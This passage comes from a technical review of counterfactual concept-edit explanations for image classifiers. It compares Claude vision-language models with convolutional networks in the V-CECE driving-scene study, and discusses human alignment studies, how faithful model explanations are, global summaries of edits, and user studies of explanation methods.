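| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 1.88 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.37 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 |

People changed their label three to five edits before the conventional classifiers, but only about one or two edits before the Claude models. Spanos and colleagues conclude that LVLMs, unlike the conventional classifiers, understand these scenes in a way compatible with human understanding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with people on the street scene with the blocked lane, but on average it changed its label almost one edit later.

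### Why short sequences look like agreement

V-CECE stops editing once the classifier changes its label, so volunteers could agree with the classifier or mark an earlier edit, but not a later one. The survey could therefore show classifiers changing their labels too late, but not too early. If a classifier switched to "move" while a pedestrian was still crossing, a volunteer who noticed could only choose "None of the above", which isn't a number of edits and so can't be counted as a later change.

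Claude's sequence for the street scene had only one edit, so anyone who thought the label should change at all had to agree with Claude.

Short sequences also produce small gaps automatically. If volunteers had picked steps at random from a sequence of *n* edits, their average pick would have been

$$\frac{n + 1}{2}$$

For Claude 3 Haiku, with an average of 2.91 edits, random picks would average 1.96, and the volunteers' picks averaged 1.88. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, random picks would average 2.67, and theirs averaged 2.69. The volunteers probably weren't guessing, but for these two classifiers the averages are not enough to distinguish real agreement from chance.

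The evidence of disagreement with the conventional classifiers is stronger. The volunteers' picks averaged between 2.2 and 2.7 for those sequences, whereas random picks would have averaged between 3.1 and 4.2. People therefore tended to see the change early in the sequence, while the classifier changed its answer several edits later.

The human figures aren't a fixed standard either. They range from 1.33 to 2.69 because the volunteers judged different edits for different classifiers. V-CECE uses each classifier's labels to choose the image it edits towards and to rank the edits in its global ordering. A fairer test would make one sequence of edits for each photograph, continue it well past the first label flip, and show it to every classifier and every volunteer. It would also include changes from "move" to "stop", which the survey left out. Spanos and colleagues acknowledge that their survey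 was small and plan to measure how much volunteers disagree.

### The full set of driving scenes

The survey covered only some of the images, and the two groups of classifiers were closer together across the whole driving test. The table lists success rates separately for V-CECE's local, global and local-global edit orderings.

| Classifier | Average edits, lowest to highest of the three orderings | Success, local | Success, global | Success, local-global |
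|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 4.77–5.37 | 88.9% | 85.8% | 84.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 4.91–5.86 | 95.4% | 81.4% | 82.1% |
| Swin | 4.71–5.35 | 94.1% | 83.8% | 82.6% |
| EfficientNet | 3.76–4.10 | 98.1% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.13–3.21 | 95.1% | 95.6% | 95.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.44–3.10 | 96.6% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.03–3.47 | 99.5% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 3.78–4.37 | 98.2% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

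EfficientNet needed about four edits here, compared with about six in the survey. That puts it level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. With the local ordering, it also had a higher success rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures don't divide cleanly between LVLMs and convolutional networks.

A high success rate is also weak evidence of human-like understanding. It means only that the label eventually changed, for whatever reason, so a classifier that changed its label after any small change to the image would score 100%.

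Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its label later with thinking than without it. Spanos and colleagues suggest that reasoning in words can interfere with visual recognition. The model may also have noticed further reasons to stop, such as a light or a person at the kerb. The volunteers saw the change later in these sequences too, which fits the second explanation, but the sequences were also longer and gave them more late steps to choose from.

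The researchers also base part of their argument on image quality. In their table, volunteers judged 59.7% of DenseNet's images visually correct by the time it changed its label, but the text gives 59.7% as the share that were incorrect. The appendix matches the table, with 64.6%, 57.9% and 56.7% correct for the three orderings, which average 59.7%. So about 40% of the images had severe defects. DenseNet may still have reacted to repainting in many cases, but most of the images on which it changed its label looked acceptable to people.

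### Other explanations for the gap

The prompt for the Claude models included an explanation that the label depends on whether the car has to move or stop "based on its surroundings", and an instruction to attend to "the semantics that define each class". DenseNet had only the labels in its training data to learn from, so some of Claude's advantage may come from the instructions. Running the same Claude models with a prompt that only listed the two labels would show how much.

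Claude 3.5 Sonnet's other roles in V-CECE may also have helped it. Choosing the order of the local edits doesn't seem to have done so, because it needed more edits with its own local ordering (3.10) than with the other two (2.65 and 2.44). It is harder to rule out that its influence on the content of the repainted areas helped, since it had that role under every ordering.

On Visual Genome, where the labels are types of scene such as "bedroom", the gap disappears:

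| Classifier | Average edits | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, a convolutional network | 2.53–2.56 | 96.4%–98.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.06–2.74 | 96.6%–99.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.68–2.96 | 93.4%–98.9% |

ResNet18 changed its label after slightly fewer edits than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It may rely on beds and ovens, as a person might, or its labels may be easy to disturb. Spanos and colleagues didn't run a human survey on these images, so the edit counts alone can't show whether ResNet18's understanding is at least as human-like as Claude's.

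The driving result therefore supports only the narrower claim that the four conventional classifiers often kept the label "stop" after an edit that people considered decisive. On their project page, Spanos and colleagues attribute this to a dependence on unrelated factors such as colour and texture. Research on texture makes that plausible, but V-CECE didn't vary colour or texture separately, so its results can't establish the cause.

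### How people and models group objects

Another way to compare people with models is to test which objects they treat as similar. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) used 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects. They also simulated 20 million choices by VGG-16, the convolutional network that performed well on scrambled photographs. For each set of three pictures, they paired the two with the most similar internal representations and counted the third as the odd one out.

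They then described every object by its strength on a limited number of dimensions, such as "food-related" or "round". A program adjusted these strengths until they predicted the choices well. In this kind of model, the probability that objects *i* and *j* form the pair and *k* is left out is

$$p(i,j) = \frac{e^{w_i \cdot w_j}}{e^{w_i \cdot w_j} + e^{w_i \cdot w_k} + e^{w_j \cdot w_k}}$$

where *w* is the list of an object's strengths. The product of two lists is large when both objects are strong on the same dimensions. To find the reason for a particular choice, the researchers deleted one dimension at a time and recalculated the probability. The dimension whose deletion changed it most counted as the most important.

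People's choices produced 68 dimensions and VGG-16's produced 70. Two raters who didn't know where each dimension came from sorted them into visual ones, such as "green", semantic ones, such as "food-related", and mixtures of the two. Semantic dimensions dominated for people, while visual and mixed ones were more important for VGG-16. Other networks showed a similar bias towards visual dimensions, though it was weaker in CLIP.

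Dimensions that seemed to match could also differ in detail. Both people and VGG-16 had a dimension related to animals, but VGG-16's was weak for some animals and strong for cages and mesh. The overall correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match.

A sizeable share of the network's choices matched people's but depended on different dimensions. Suppose the three objects are a lemon, a banana and a white golf ball. A person may leave out the golf ball because the other two are food, and a network may leave it out because the other two are yellow. If an edit turns the lemon white, the person would still pair the lemon with the banana, but the network might pair it with the golf ball. Agreement on unedited pictures doesn't guarantee agreement after an edit.

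Language models seem closer to people in the kinds of dimensions they use. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from such models and derived 66 dimensions that people could interpret (*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*). *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5, which is text-only, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, and lists "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern" among the dimensions. According to a Xinhua news report (2025), models trained on images as well as text matched people's choices better than the others. Du and colleagues describe the models' representations as similar to people's in fundamental ways but not identical.

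However, a model with recognisable dimensions doesn't necessarily make the same choices as people. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open LVLM, on 453,642 human choices. When the models answered immediately, they agreed with people 37% to 41% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. When they reasoned step by step before answering, agreement rose to between 52% and 55%. The highest achievable score was about 69%, because people don't always agree with each other.

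Step-by-step reasoning brought these models closer to people, whereas in V-CECE it delayed the label flip. The tasks differ, and reasoning may help more with comparing objects than with spotting a change in a street. E and colleagues also told the smallest model which dimension had mattered most to people for each choice. Its agreement with people fell from 53% to 49%, so naming the human reason was not enough to make the model use it as people do. Training on written reasons raised agreement to about 57% for all but the largest model, which reached 56%.

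E and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's size and architecture had almost no effect on its agreement with people, while its training data and training objective had a much larger effect. Claude may therefore have changed its label earlier than DenseNet in V-CECE because it was trained on a far wider range of images and text, rather than because LVLMs in general process scenes as people do.

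### Edits that LVLMs overlook

LVLMs can miss a change that is obvious to people. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used image generators to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They also added a fourth stripe to a three-striped shoe logo and altered flags, chessboards and other familiar things. They then asked five LVLMs to count the legs, stripes or pieces.

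All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered animals, their average accuracy was 2%, and about 94% of their answers gave the usual number of legs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also one of V-CECE's classifiers, got none of the altered animals right and was right 8% of the time on the altered shoe logos.

The extra legs weren't hard to see. In a separate test, 78 people counted the legs of the altered animals correctly 50% of the time after looking for 0.2 seconds and 94% of the time after looking for two seconds.

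Vo and colleagues looked for the source of the error in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. Its image encoder turns the picture into numbers, and its language model uses those numbers to write an answer. A simple classifier given only the encoder's output distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals 95% of the time. The complete model was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. The encoder's output therefore contained information about the extra leg, but the language model's bias toward "four" outweighed it. Larger models may fail for other reasons.

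This doesn't directly contradict V-CECE's results. A five-legged dog is still a dog, so a classifier that misses the extra leg still gives the right label. Edits that make a scene unusual are riskier, but V-CECE prompts Claude to keep its edits plausible, so the edited picture rarely conflicts with an LVLM's learned priors. Removing a car from a street, for example, leaves an ordinary empty lane.

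Removing an oven from a kitchen is different, because kitchens normally have one. According to Vo and colleagues, a 2024 study by Moon Ye-Bin and colleagues removed common objects from scenes and found that LVLMs often answered as though the objects were still there. An LVLM that still labels the scene "kitchen" after the oven is removed may therefore be answering as though the oven were there, rather than treating an oven as unnecessary for a kitchen. Asking the model whether the image contains an oven would help to distinguish these explanations.

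Vo and colleagues also tested two newer models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4. Across all seven kinds of task, GPT-5 averaged 31% and Grok-4 averaged 18%, compared with 17% for the original five models. GPT-5 reached 85% on chessboards with a missing or replaced piece, but only 5% on the animals. Models have advanced considerably since then, so these percentages may not apply to models from late 2026.

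The weakness also isn't common to all LVLMs. Moondream-2B, a very small model trained to point at each object it counts, answered correctly for 74% of the altered animals. Removing the background from the pictures raised the average accuracy of the original five models from 17% to 38%, probably because less of the picture suggested the familiar answer.

### Whether a model's stated reasons survive an edit

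An LVLM can also say why it gave an answer, which provides a further test of whether it changes for the same reason as people. If a model explains "stop" by pointing to a red light, someone can turn the light green and ask again. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, automated this procedure:

1. The LVLM answers a question about an image and explains its answer.
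2. A language model extracts the visible things that the explanation relies on, up to two per image.
3. An image editor changes one of them, and a program checks that the change is mostly in the right place.
4. The LVLM answers and explains again, and a language model judges the result.

The answer doesn't always have to change. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it should still answer "car" when the headlights are gone, but it should no longer mention them. The score for an image with *k* edits is

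$$\text{CCS} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} AC_i \cdot EF_i$$

*AC* is 1 if the new answer fits the edited image, and *EF* is 1 if the new explanation relies only on what the edited image shows. Each is otherwise 0, and an edit counts as a success only if both are 1.

Ding and colleagues chose 300 pairs of images and questions, 80 of them from driving scenes:

| Model | All questions | Driving |
|---|---|---|
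| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Even the best models failed on about a third of the edits to driving scenes. Their ranking is uncertain because the driving set is small. Gemini's 95% confidence interval, for example, is 0.54 to 0.76.

The models' answers generally fitted the edited images better than their explanations did. After the first edit, 71% of Gemini's answers fitted the new image, compared with 61% of its explanations. In one example, a model identified a racket by its strings. After an editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still mentioned the strings.

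Claude may change its answer from "stop" to "move" at the same edit as a person but for a different reason. V-CECE compares only labels, so it can't detect this kind of failure. Ding and colleagues didn't test any Claude models, so it's unknown how often this happens with V-CECE's classifiers.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B how many axles a vehicle had. It was right for 69% of the original driving images but only 34.5% of the edited ones. This resembles the failure with extra legs, although they didn't measure how often the model gave the usual number.

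The automatic scores are reasonably reliable. Two people who checked 100 of the edits agreed with each other on 88, and the program's verdict matched theirs on 83 of those 88. But when GPT-5.2 did the extraction and judging instead, Gemini's score fell from 0.60 to 0.54. The check on the edits was also lenient, since it allowed changes to almost 30% of the pixels outside the target area. Because the researchers picked questions that were sensitive to edits, the scores don't estimate how often models fail on ordinary images.

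Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If a model's explanation still includes strings after they have been removed, the explanation doesn't fit the picture. But a model that passes may still have relied on something its explanation leaves out, because the test edits only what the explanation names.

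## Do edits totalled over many images describe the classifier?

Ranking edits over a whole dataset can expose a fault that no single explanation makes obvious. The Athens group has reported three such faults. The researchers knew about the first in advance, but the other two surprised them.

### Faults that the totals revealed

Filandrianos and colleagues began with the artificial scenes of CLEVR-Hans3. Its first class contains scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training images but can be any colour in the test images. The network they trained reached 99% accuracy on images with the same regularity, but on the test images its F1 score for the first class was only 0.27, where 1 is perfect.

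They then built an explanation dataset from the test images and totalled the edits that led from the second class to the first. The highest-scoring additions were "grey", "grey large cube" and "grey large", so the totals recovered the planted bias. This is good evidence that the method can work. The colours in the test images are random, so the preference for grey must have come from the network's labels.

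The training images contained a second planted regularity. The second class requires a small metal cube and a small sphere, and in training the sphere was always metal too. In the edits from the second class to the third, "metal" was among the main removals. But those edits would remove metal cubes even if the network had no bias about spheres, so the total for "metal" doesn't reveal that bias.

Filandrianos and colleagues also totalled the edits that led to "computer room" for the Places classifier on COCO photographs. These edits very often added people but never laptops or computers. The researchers suspected a bug, but then found that most of the images with this label showed people working in rooms that looked like laboratories, with no computers in them. They concluded that people mattered more than laptops for this class.

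Their choice of photographs weakens that conclusion. They selected only images that COCO labels as containing a bed or a dining table, which would exclude many ordinary computer rooms. The totals show that the classifier can misclassify a room of people as a computer room, but not that it would ignore the computers in a real one.

The same selection undermines another of their conclusions, that the classifier associates veterinarians' offices with beds. They inferred this because the edits from "bedroom" to "veterinarian's office" didn't remove beds. But every image in the dataset had a bed or a dining table, including those the classifier labelled "veterinarian's office".

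The third finding comes from *Choose your Data Wisely*, which examines a competition-winning classifier that detects COVID-19 from cough recordings. The explanation dataset, Smarty4covid, contains similar recordings with notes on each person's sex, symptoms and medical history. The researchers left out facts that a recording can't convey, such as vaccination status. In the edits from "negative" to "positive", "female" scored 0.25 and "male" −0.254, so changing the person's sex from male to female was a common edit. The researchers then checked the classifier's training data, in which 42% of the women and 27% of the men had COVID-19.

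That check makes the finding convincing, because the scores alone could also have arisen if more of the women in Smarty4covid were ill. The evidence for the learned link is still indirect, since nobody altered a recording to sound like the other sex and ran the classifier again.

In the same ranking, "symptom" scored −1.298. A negative score means that the edits mostly remove a concept, but Dervakos and colleagues describe "symptom" as the top addition. If the sign is right, the edits changed the classifier's result to positive mostly by removing symptoms. The sign may be a misprint, but the scores for individual symptoms, such as "dry cough" (−0.19), are also negative.

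### Additions and removals that cancel

Like "human" in the earlier example with bedrooms and veterinarians' offices, a concept that matters in both directions can get an importance score of zero. Suppose that in 100 scenes labelled "stop", 40 edits delete a red traffic light and 40 others insert a green one. If the vocabulary has only "traffic light", its score is

$$\frac{40 - 40}{100} = 0$$

A bench that three edits insert would score 0.03 and rank above it.

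In the CLEVR-Hans3 ranking, the effects of some edits partly cancelled out. "Grey large" scored lower than "grey large cube" because some edits removed large grey objects that may not have been cubes. This did no harm because both concepts still ranked near the top. Cancellation would be more harmful in a ranking of broad concepts such as "person" or "vehicle", which combine things that can push a label in opposite directions.

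### Do the totals describe the images?

For the change from "bedroom" to "kitchen", the main edits removed beds and added refrigerators. Any accurate classifier would produce much the same ranking of edits, because bedrooms and kitchens differ in this way. The totals are more informative about a classifier when its labels are wrong, for example when it labels a bedroom with a cat as a veterinarian's office.

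Even then, the pattern may come from the explanation dataset. Dervakos and colleagues tested this by repeating the change from "bedroom" to "veterinarian's office" with photographs from Visual Genome. They found very similar results and concluded that the biases came from the classifier.

The two datasets are less independent than this conclusion requires. *Visual Relationship Detection using Scene Graphs* (2020) describes Visual Genome's 108,249 images as the overlap between COCO and YFCC100M. The second test therefore drew on the same pool of photographs as the first, and some images may have appeared in both. If bedrooms with pets are unusually common in that pool, that would affect both rankings.

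The descriptions changed, since COCO labels 91 object categories, whereas *Visual Genome* (2016) reports an average of 21 objects per image from a far larger vocabulary. The two rankings still shared a concept hierarchy because both datasets used WordNet. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) notes that Visual Genome links all its objects, attributes and relations to WordNet entries.

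The cross-check is therefore reasonable evidence that the result doesn't depend on COCO's short list of labels, but weak evidence that it doesn't depend on the photographs. It also covered only one pair of classes, and the researchers compared the two charts by eye. When Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier with two differently labelled datasets, the explanations differed greatly.

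A more direct check would be to train a second classifier to recognise rooms from a known cue, such as wall colour, and total the edits again on the same images. If beds and refrigerators still had the highest totals, the totals would describe the rooms rather than the classifier.

### Tested edits produce a shorter list

A method that carries out its edits can stop as soon as the label changes, which should remove some of the noise. Spanos and colleagues compared V-CECE, which carries out edits, with the 2023 method, which only lists them, on Visual Genome images that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had labelled "bedroom". V-CECE gave 12 edits of non-zero importance, compared with 121 for the 2023 method. They conclude that V-CECE's global explanations are much less noisy.

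A list of 12 edits is easier to read, but part of the reduction comes from making fewer edits per image, which usually means fewer different edits overall. V-CECE made about three edits per image with this classifier, compared with about 13 for the older method. To measure how much the testing contributed, someone could pick three edits at random from each of the older method's lists and count how many different ones remain.

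The order of the edits can also shorten the list. V-CECE's global ordering starts with the edits that ranked highest before any testing. These get more chances to flip a label, and edits further down may never be tried. A short list could therefore partly reproduce the untested ranking. GIFT avoids this by testing each general statement separately and measuring its effect.

### Comparing the classifiers' totals

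Spanos and colleagues also used the totals to compare classifiers on the driving scenes. For each classifier, they report the importance of the most prominent concept and the number of concepts with nonzero importance. They see a significant gap between the conventional classifiers and the LVLMs, and take it as a sign of randomness in how the conventional ones decide.

The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The third averages V-CECE's edit counts over its three orderings, and the last multiplies that average by the top importance score:

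| Classifier | Top importance | Concepts with non-zero importance | Average edits per image | Top importance × edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.16 ± 0.03 | 40 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Swin | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 55 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| EfficientNet | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 49 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| DenseNet | 0.23 ± 0.04 | 35 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.23 ± 0.04 | 39 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.32 ± 0.05 | 27 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
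| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 31 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.40 ± 0.06 | 28 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

Claude 3 Haiku and DenseNet tie at 0.23, and Haiku's edits are spread over slightly more concepts than DenseNet's, so the two families don't separate cleanly. The gap between the three Sonnet results and all the others is clearer.

Even that gap may largely reflect sequence length. Spanos and colleagues' formula, as written, divides by the number of edits, not the number of images. If V-CECE removes one car from every scene, "car" scores 1 when that is the only edit but 0.2 when each scene also gets four other edits. The last column roughly corrects for this by estimating how often the top concept came up per image. On this estimate, DenseNet is slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Haiku is lowest.

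The correction also removes the effect of thinking on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its top score fell from 0.40 to 0.32 when it wrote out its reasoning, which Spanos and colleagues take as confirmation that thinking adds randomness. But the sequences also grew longer, and the estimate per image stayed at 1.3.

The names of the concepts are more informative than the scores. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most common edits removed cars, poles, streetlights and people. For Haiku, they involved cars, vegetation, poles and people. Spanos and colleagues describe Haiku's link between vegetation and "stop" as inaccurate, but a streetlight isn't a reason to stop either. Poles, streetlights and trees are also common in street photographs, so edits may remove them often because they are there. Dividing the number of label flips by the number of times V-CECE tried each removal would help to distinguish a concept's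 effect on the label from its frequency in the images.

### One summary or many particulars

A summary is useful only if the images have something in common. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, from December 2025, examines what happens when a method gives too many images the same explanation. It compares CounTEX with a new method, DeX, on classifiers that decide whether a photograph is private or public.

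CounTEX chooses from one fixed list of concepts for every image. DeX starts from the image itself:

1. An LVLM describes the photograph, and a language model reduces the description to short tags, such as "woman" or "romantic moment".
2. DeX forms every combination of up to three tags.
3. It subtracts each combination from the classifier's representation of the image and checks whether the label changes.
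4. From the combinations that change it, DeX picks three that differ from one another and offer a good balance between a small change and a confident new label.

CounTEX gave identical or very similar explanations for a large share of the images, a fault called explanation collapse. DeX's explanations varied much more and fitted the images better. About 75% to 77% of the tags in DeX's explanations described something that a separate program found in the image, compared with 35% of CounTEX's top three concepts on one dataset and 15% on the other. CounTEX could flip every label, but it often changed more than 50 concepts to do so.

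The comparison favours DeX in some ways. The researchers had to rebuild CounTEX because its code wasn't public, and they put together its concept list themselves. DeX's tags come from each image's description, so they will vary between images whatever the classifier does. Variety alone doesn't show that the explanations are accurate. If a classifier labels a photograph "private" whenever it contains a face, a good method should give the same explanation each time. CounTEX's repetition is a fault mainly because so many of the repeated concepts weren't in the images.

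The researchers also tested how easily the labels changed by chance, by adding random noise to each image's representation up to 200 times. On one dataset, this flipped the label of 46% of the images at least once, compared with 92% for DeX. The share fell to 26% when they counted only confident flips. A total that counts every flip equally would therefore include many that have nothing to do with the named concept.

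DeX can still produce a summary. When the researchers grouped its explanations by topic, nudity and intimate moments dominated the explanations for one dataset, while those for the other covered a wider range, including documents, cars and smartphones. Grouping keeps related explanations together even when their wording differs, but the researchers warn that different settings might produce different groups.

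A compromise is to explain one group of cases at a time. Filandrianos and colleagues give the example of a PhD student and musician who is refused a loan. The applicant could ask what usually gets musicians accepted, then ask the same about PhD students. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of 14 general counterfactual methods on 18 datasets, provides some support for this approach. GLANCE, which finds rules for subgroups, changed the model's answer about as reliably as methods that treat each case separately. AReS, which explains the whole dataset at once, often failed. But another global method, GLOBE-CE, did well with small changes, and no method was best on every measure.

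### What a global explanation can guarantee

Part of this trade-off is unavoidable. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) considers nine properties that people might want from a counterfactual method, and proves that no method can have certain combinations of them. Two of these impossibility theorems apply directly to global explanations. If a method always gives a non-empty explanation, and gives the same one for every input with the same label, it can't guarantee either that the explanation includes only features the input has or that it includes only features the input lacks.

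A single edit may not explain every picture with the same label, even when each picture has an obvious explanation. Suppose a classifier labels pictures "no pets", "one pet" or "two pets" according to whether they contain a cat, a dog, both or neither. Some of the "one pet" pictures show only a cat, and others only a dog. "Remove the cat" doesn't apply to the dog pictures, and "add a cat" doesn't apply to the cat pictures.

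The importance score avoids the theorems' limits only because it is no longer meant to explain every image. For the change from "one pet" to "two pets", "cat" and "dog" would each score 0.5 if the two kinds of picture were equally common. The tally is correct, but it doesn't show which pictures need which animal.

Some classes have an explanation that always holds. In Amgoud and Cooper's example, a classifier decides where to take a friend. It chooses the beach whenever the weather is hot. It chooses the mountains if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise, it chooses the cinema. Hot weather is necessary for the beach, so any other temperature changes that decision. No single feature is necessary for the mountains, because the two cases that lead there share neither a temperature nor an activity.

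Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods give a weaker kind of explanation, which guarantees a change for only one input. For example, if it is freezing and the friend likes reading, the classifier chooses the cinema, and switching "reading" to "skiing" changes its choice to the mountains. But in mild weather, it chooses the cinema even if the friend likes skiing. A high total for "add skiing" wouldn't show that the effect of this edit depends on the weather.

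The explanations in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) include such conditions by specifying which features change, which must stay the same and which can vary. The paper's example has three yes-or-no features and can be read as a traffic rule: a car moves if the light is green and the lane is clear, or if a police officer waves it on. Suppose the light is green, the lane is blocked and there is no officer. One explanation is to clear the lane and keep the light green, with or without an officer. The other is to have an officer wave the car on, regardless of the light and the lane.

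The method first looks for a smallest set of changes that flips the answer. It then checks which other features can vary without the new answer ever changing back. The resulting explanation holds for a range of inputs around the original, but it isn't global because it starts from one case.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested this on 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets. The explanations usually changed only one feature. On average, 58% of the features were free to vary for models built from decision trees, but only 17% for small neural networks. About a fifth of the explanations for the neural networks covered only a single input. Improving the choice of the new input raised the share of free features to 22%.

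The researchers also tried to list every smallest change for the tree models. One prediction had 17,697, and in 428 cases the search didn't finish within five minutes. If a method returns only one smallest change per case, its totals may reflect arbitrary choices among several.

These guarantees aren't available for photographs. The neural networks in the test had at most 1,121 parameters, whereas an image classifier has millions, and its inputs are pixels rather than lanes and traffic lights. But the results of concept edits could be reported in the same form as the explanation. For example, someone could remove the car ahead from scenes with a green light, a red light and no light, and report the success rate for each light condition instead of a single total for "car".

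## Do concept edits help people predict what a classifier will do?

An explanation of a classifier should help people predict what it will do with a new picture. Few user studies of concept edits test this. Some ask which of two explanations people prefer, and others test whether explanations teach people to tell the classes apart. People can do both without learning anything about the classifier. For example, someone might like a clear explanation of how two seabirds differ and learn to recognise both, even though the classifier separates them by the colour of the water. The V-CECE survey doesn't test prediction either, because Spanos and colleagues asked volunteers when they would change the label themselves, not when the classifier would.

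### Which explanations people prefer

In *Choose your Data Wisely*, the Athens group asked 33 people to compare its concept sets with region exchange, the white-box method that swaps matching regions between two photographs. Each person saw a photograph of a bird and the two counterfactual photographs that the methods had chosen for it. They then said which of those two birds was closer in meaning to the original, ignoring posture and background. For *Structure Your Data*, the group expanded the survey to cover its graph method, with 33 software engineering students who knew nothing about bird species. The table gives the share of answers:

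| Comparison | Preferred the group's newer method | Preferred the other method | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept sets against region exchange (ResNet-50) | 34.9% | 14.7% | 50.4% |
| Concept sets against region exchange (VGG-16) | 23.7% | 13.7% | 62.7% |
| Graphs against region exchange | 48.4% | 26.3% | 25.3% |
| Graphs against concept sets | 48.9% | 19.3% | 31.8% |

In the 2023 survey, at least half the answers were "can't tell", because the two methods often chose similar or even identical photographs. The researchers describe the two methods' results as similar. In their conclusion, they still cite the survey as evidence that users find the explanations understandable and satisfactory, but participants were asked only which birds looked alike.

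The 2024 preferences are clearer. Students preferred the graph method about 2.5 times as often as concept sets and 1.8 times as often as region exchange, and the researchers report that both differences are statistically significant. But their test assumes that all the answers are independent, and each student could judge as many birds as they liked. A few students with consistent tastes who judged many birds could have influenced the totals.

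The question also suits methods that retrieve a whole photograph. Region exchange searches for the parts that change the classifier's answer, not for the most similar bird. Participants could also answer it without knowing that a classifier was involved.

Dimitriou and colleagues also surveyed people for U-CECE in 2026, but the results they report again concern the quality of the retrieved images, not what people learned about the classifier.

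### Teaching people to recognise birds

Goyal and colleagues tested whether a classifier's explanations can help people learn. Participants assigned photographs of birds to one of two species, called only "Alpha" and "Bravo". During training, an example photograph accompanied each option. If a participant chose wrongly, the screen highlighted the region of the bird that would have to change and the matching region of a bird from the other species. In the test, participants classified new photographs without examples or feedback.

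Each session had nine training photographs and five test photographs. The 26 participants, all graduate students of machine learning, completed about six sessions each. Some sessions used the counterfactual feedback, some used a saliency map from a method called Grad-CAM, and some only told participants that they were wrong:

| Feedback after a mistake | Correct answers in the test |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual regions | 78.8% |
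| Saliency map | 74.3% |
| No explanation | 71.1% |

The counterfactual feedback raised the average score by about 0.4 questions on a five-question test. Goyal and colleagues could be only 87% confident that it was better than no explanation and 51% confident that it was better than the saliency map, both below the 95% that researchers usually require. The gain was larger, from 61.7% to 72.4%, among people without a background in machine learning, but there were only nine of them.

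In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) ran a larger version with 25 online workers and 155 pairs of species. They blurred everything outside the highlighted regions during training, so the workers could learn only from the explanation. They compared their region-exchange method with Goyal and colleagues' method and with SCOUT, which also highlights regions. Unlike the other two, theirs favours swaps between the same parts of the two birds, such as a wing for a wing.

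| Method | Randomly chosen photographs | Photographs on which the new method matched parts best |
|---|---|---|
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 80.5% | 82.1% |
| Goyal and colleagues | 76.7% | 64.3% |
| SCOUT | 77.4% | 62.8% |

For the last column, the researchers deliberately picked photographs on which their method matched parts much better than the others did. A person who sees one bird's wing next to another bird's head, with everything else blurred, has little to compare. The method by Goyal and colleagues chooses each swap because it moves the classifier towards the other species, so swapping a wing for a head can accurately describe the classifier and still teach people badly. Explanations that make sense to people do better in teaching experiments, whether or not they describe the classifier well.

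### Learning from graphs without pictures

The Athens group adapted this experiment for *Structure Your Data*. Seventeen students studied photographs of two unnamed species with their scene graphs, where colours marked the concepts to add, delete or replace. Another 16 saw only the marked graphs. Both groups were then tested on sorting new photographs into the two species.

The students who had seen photographs were right 93.9% of the time, and those who had learned from graphs alone were right 89.3% of the time. The graph-only group had read descriptions such as "beak – shape – cone" and then had to find the cone-shaped beak in photographs of birds they had never seen labelled. Their accuracy is good evidence that the edits express visible differences between species in words that people can use.

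The comparison with region exchange is weaker because *Structure Your Data* takes the region exchange score, 82.1%, from the earlier experiment by Vandenhende and colleagues. The participants in that experiment were online workers rather than engineering students, they saw blurred photographs, and the classifier was VGG-16 rather than ResNet-50. Differences in participants or materials could explain some of the gap, even though the Athens group used the higher of the two published scores (the other was 80.5%, on random photographs).

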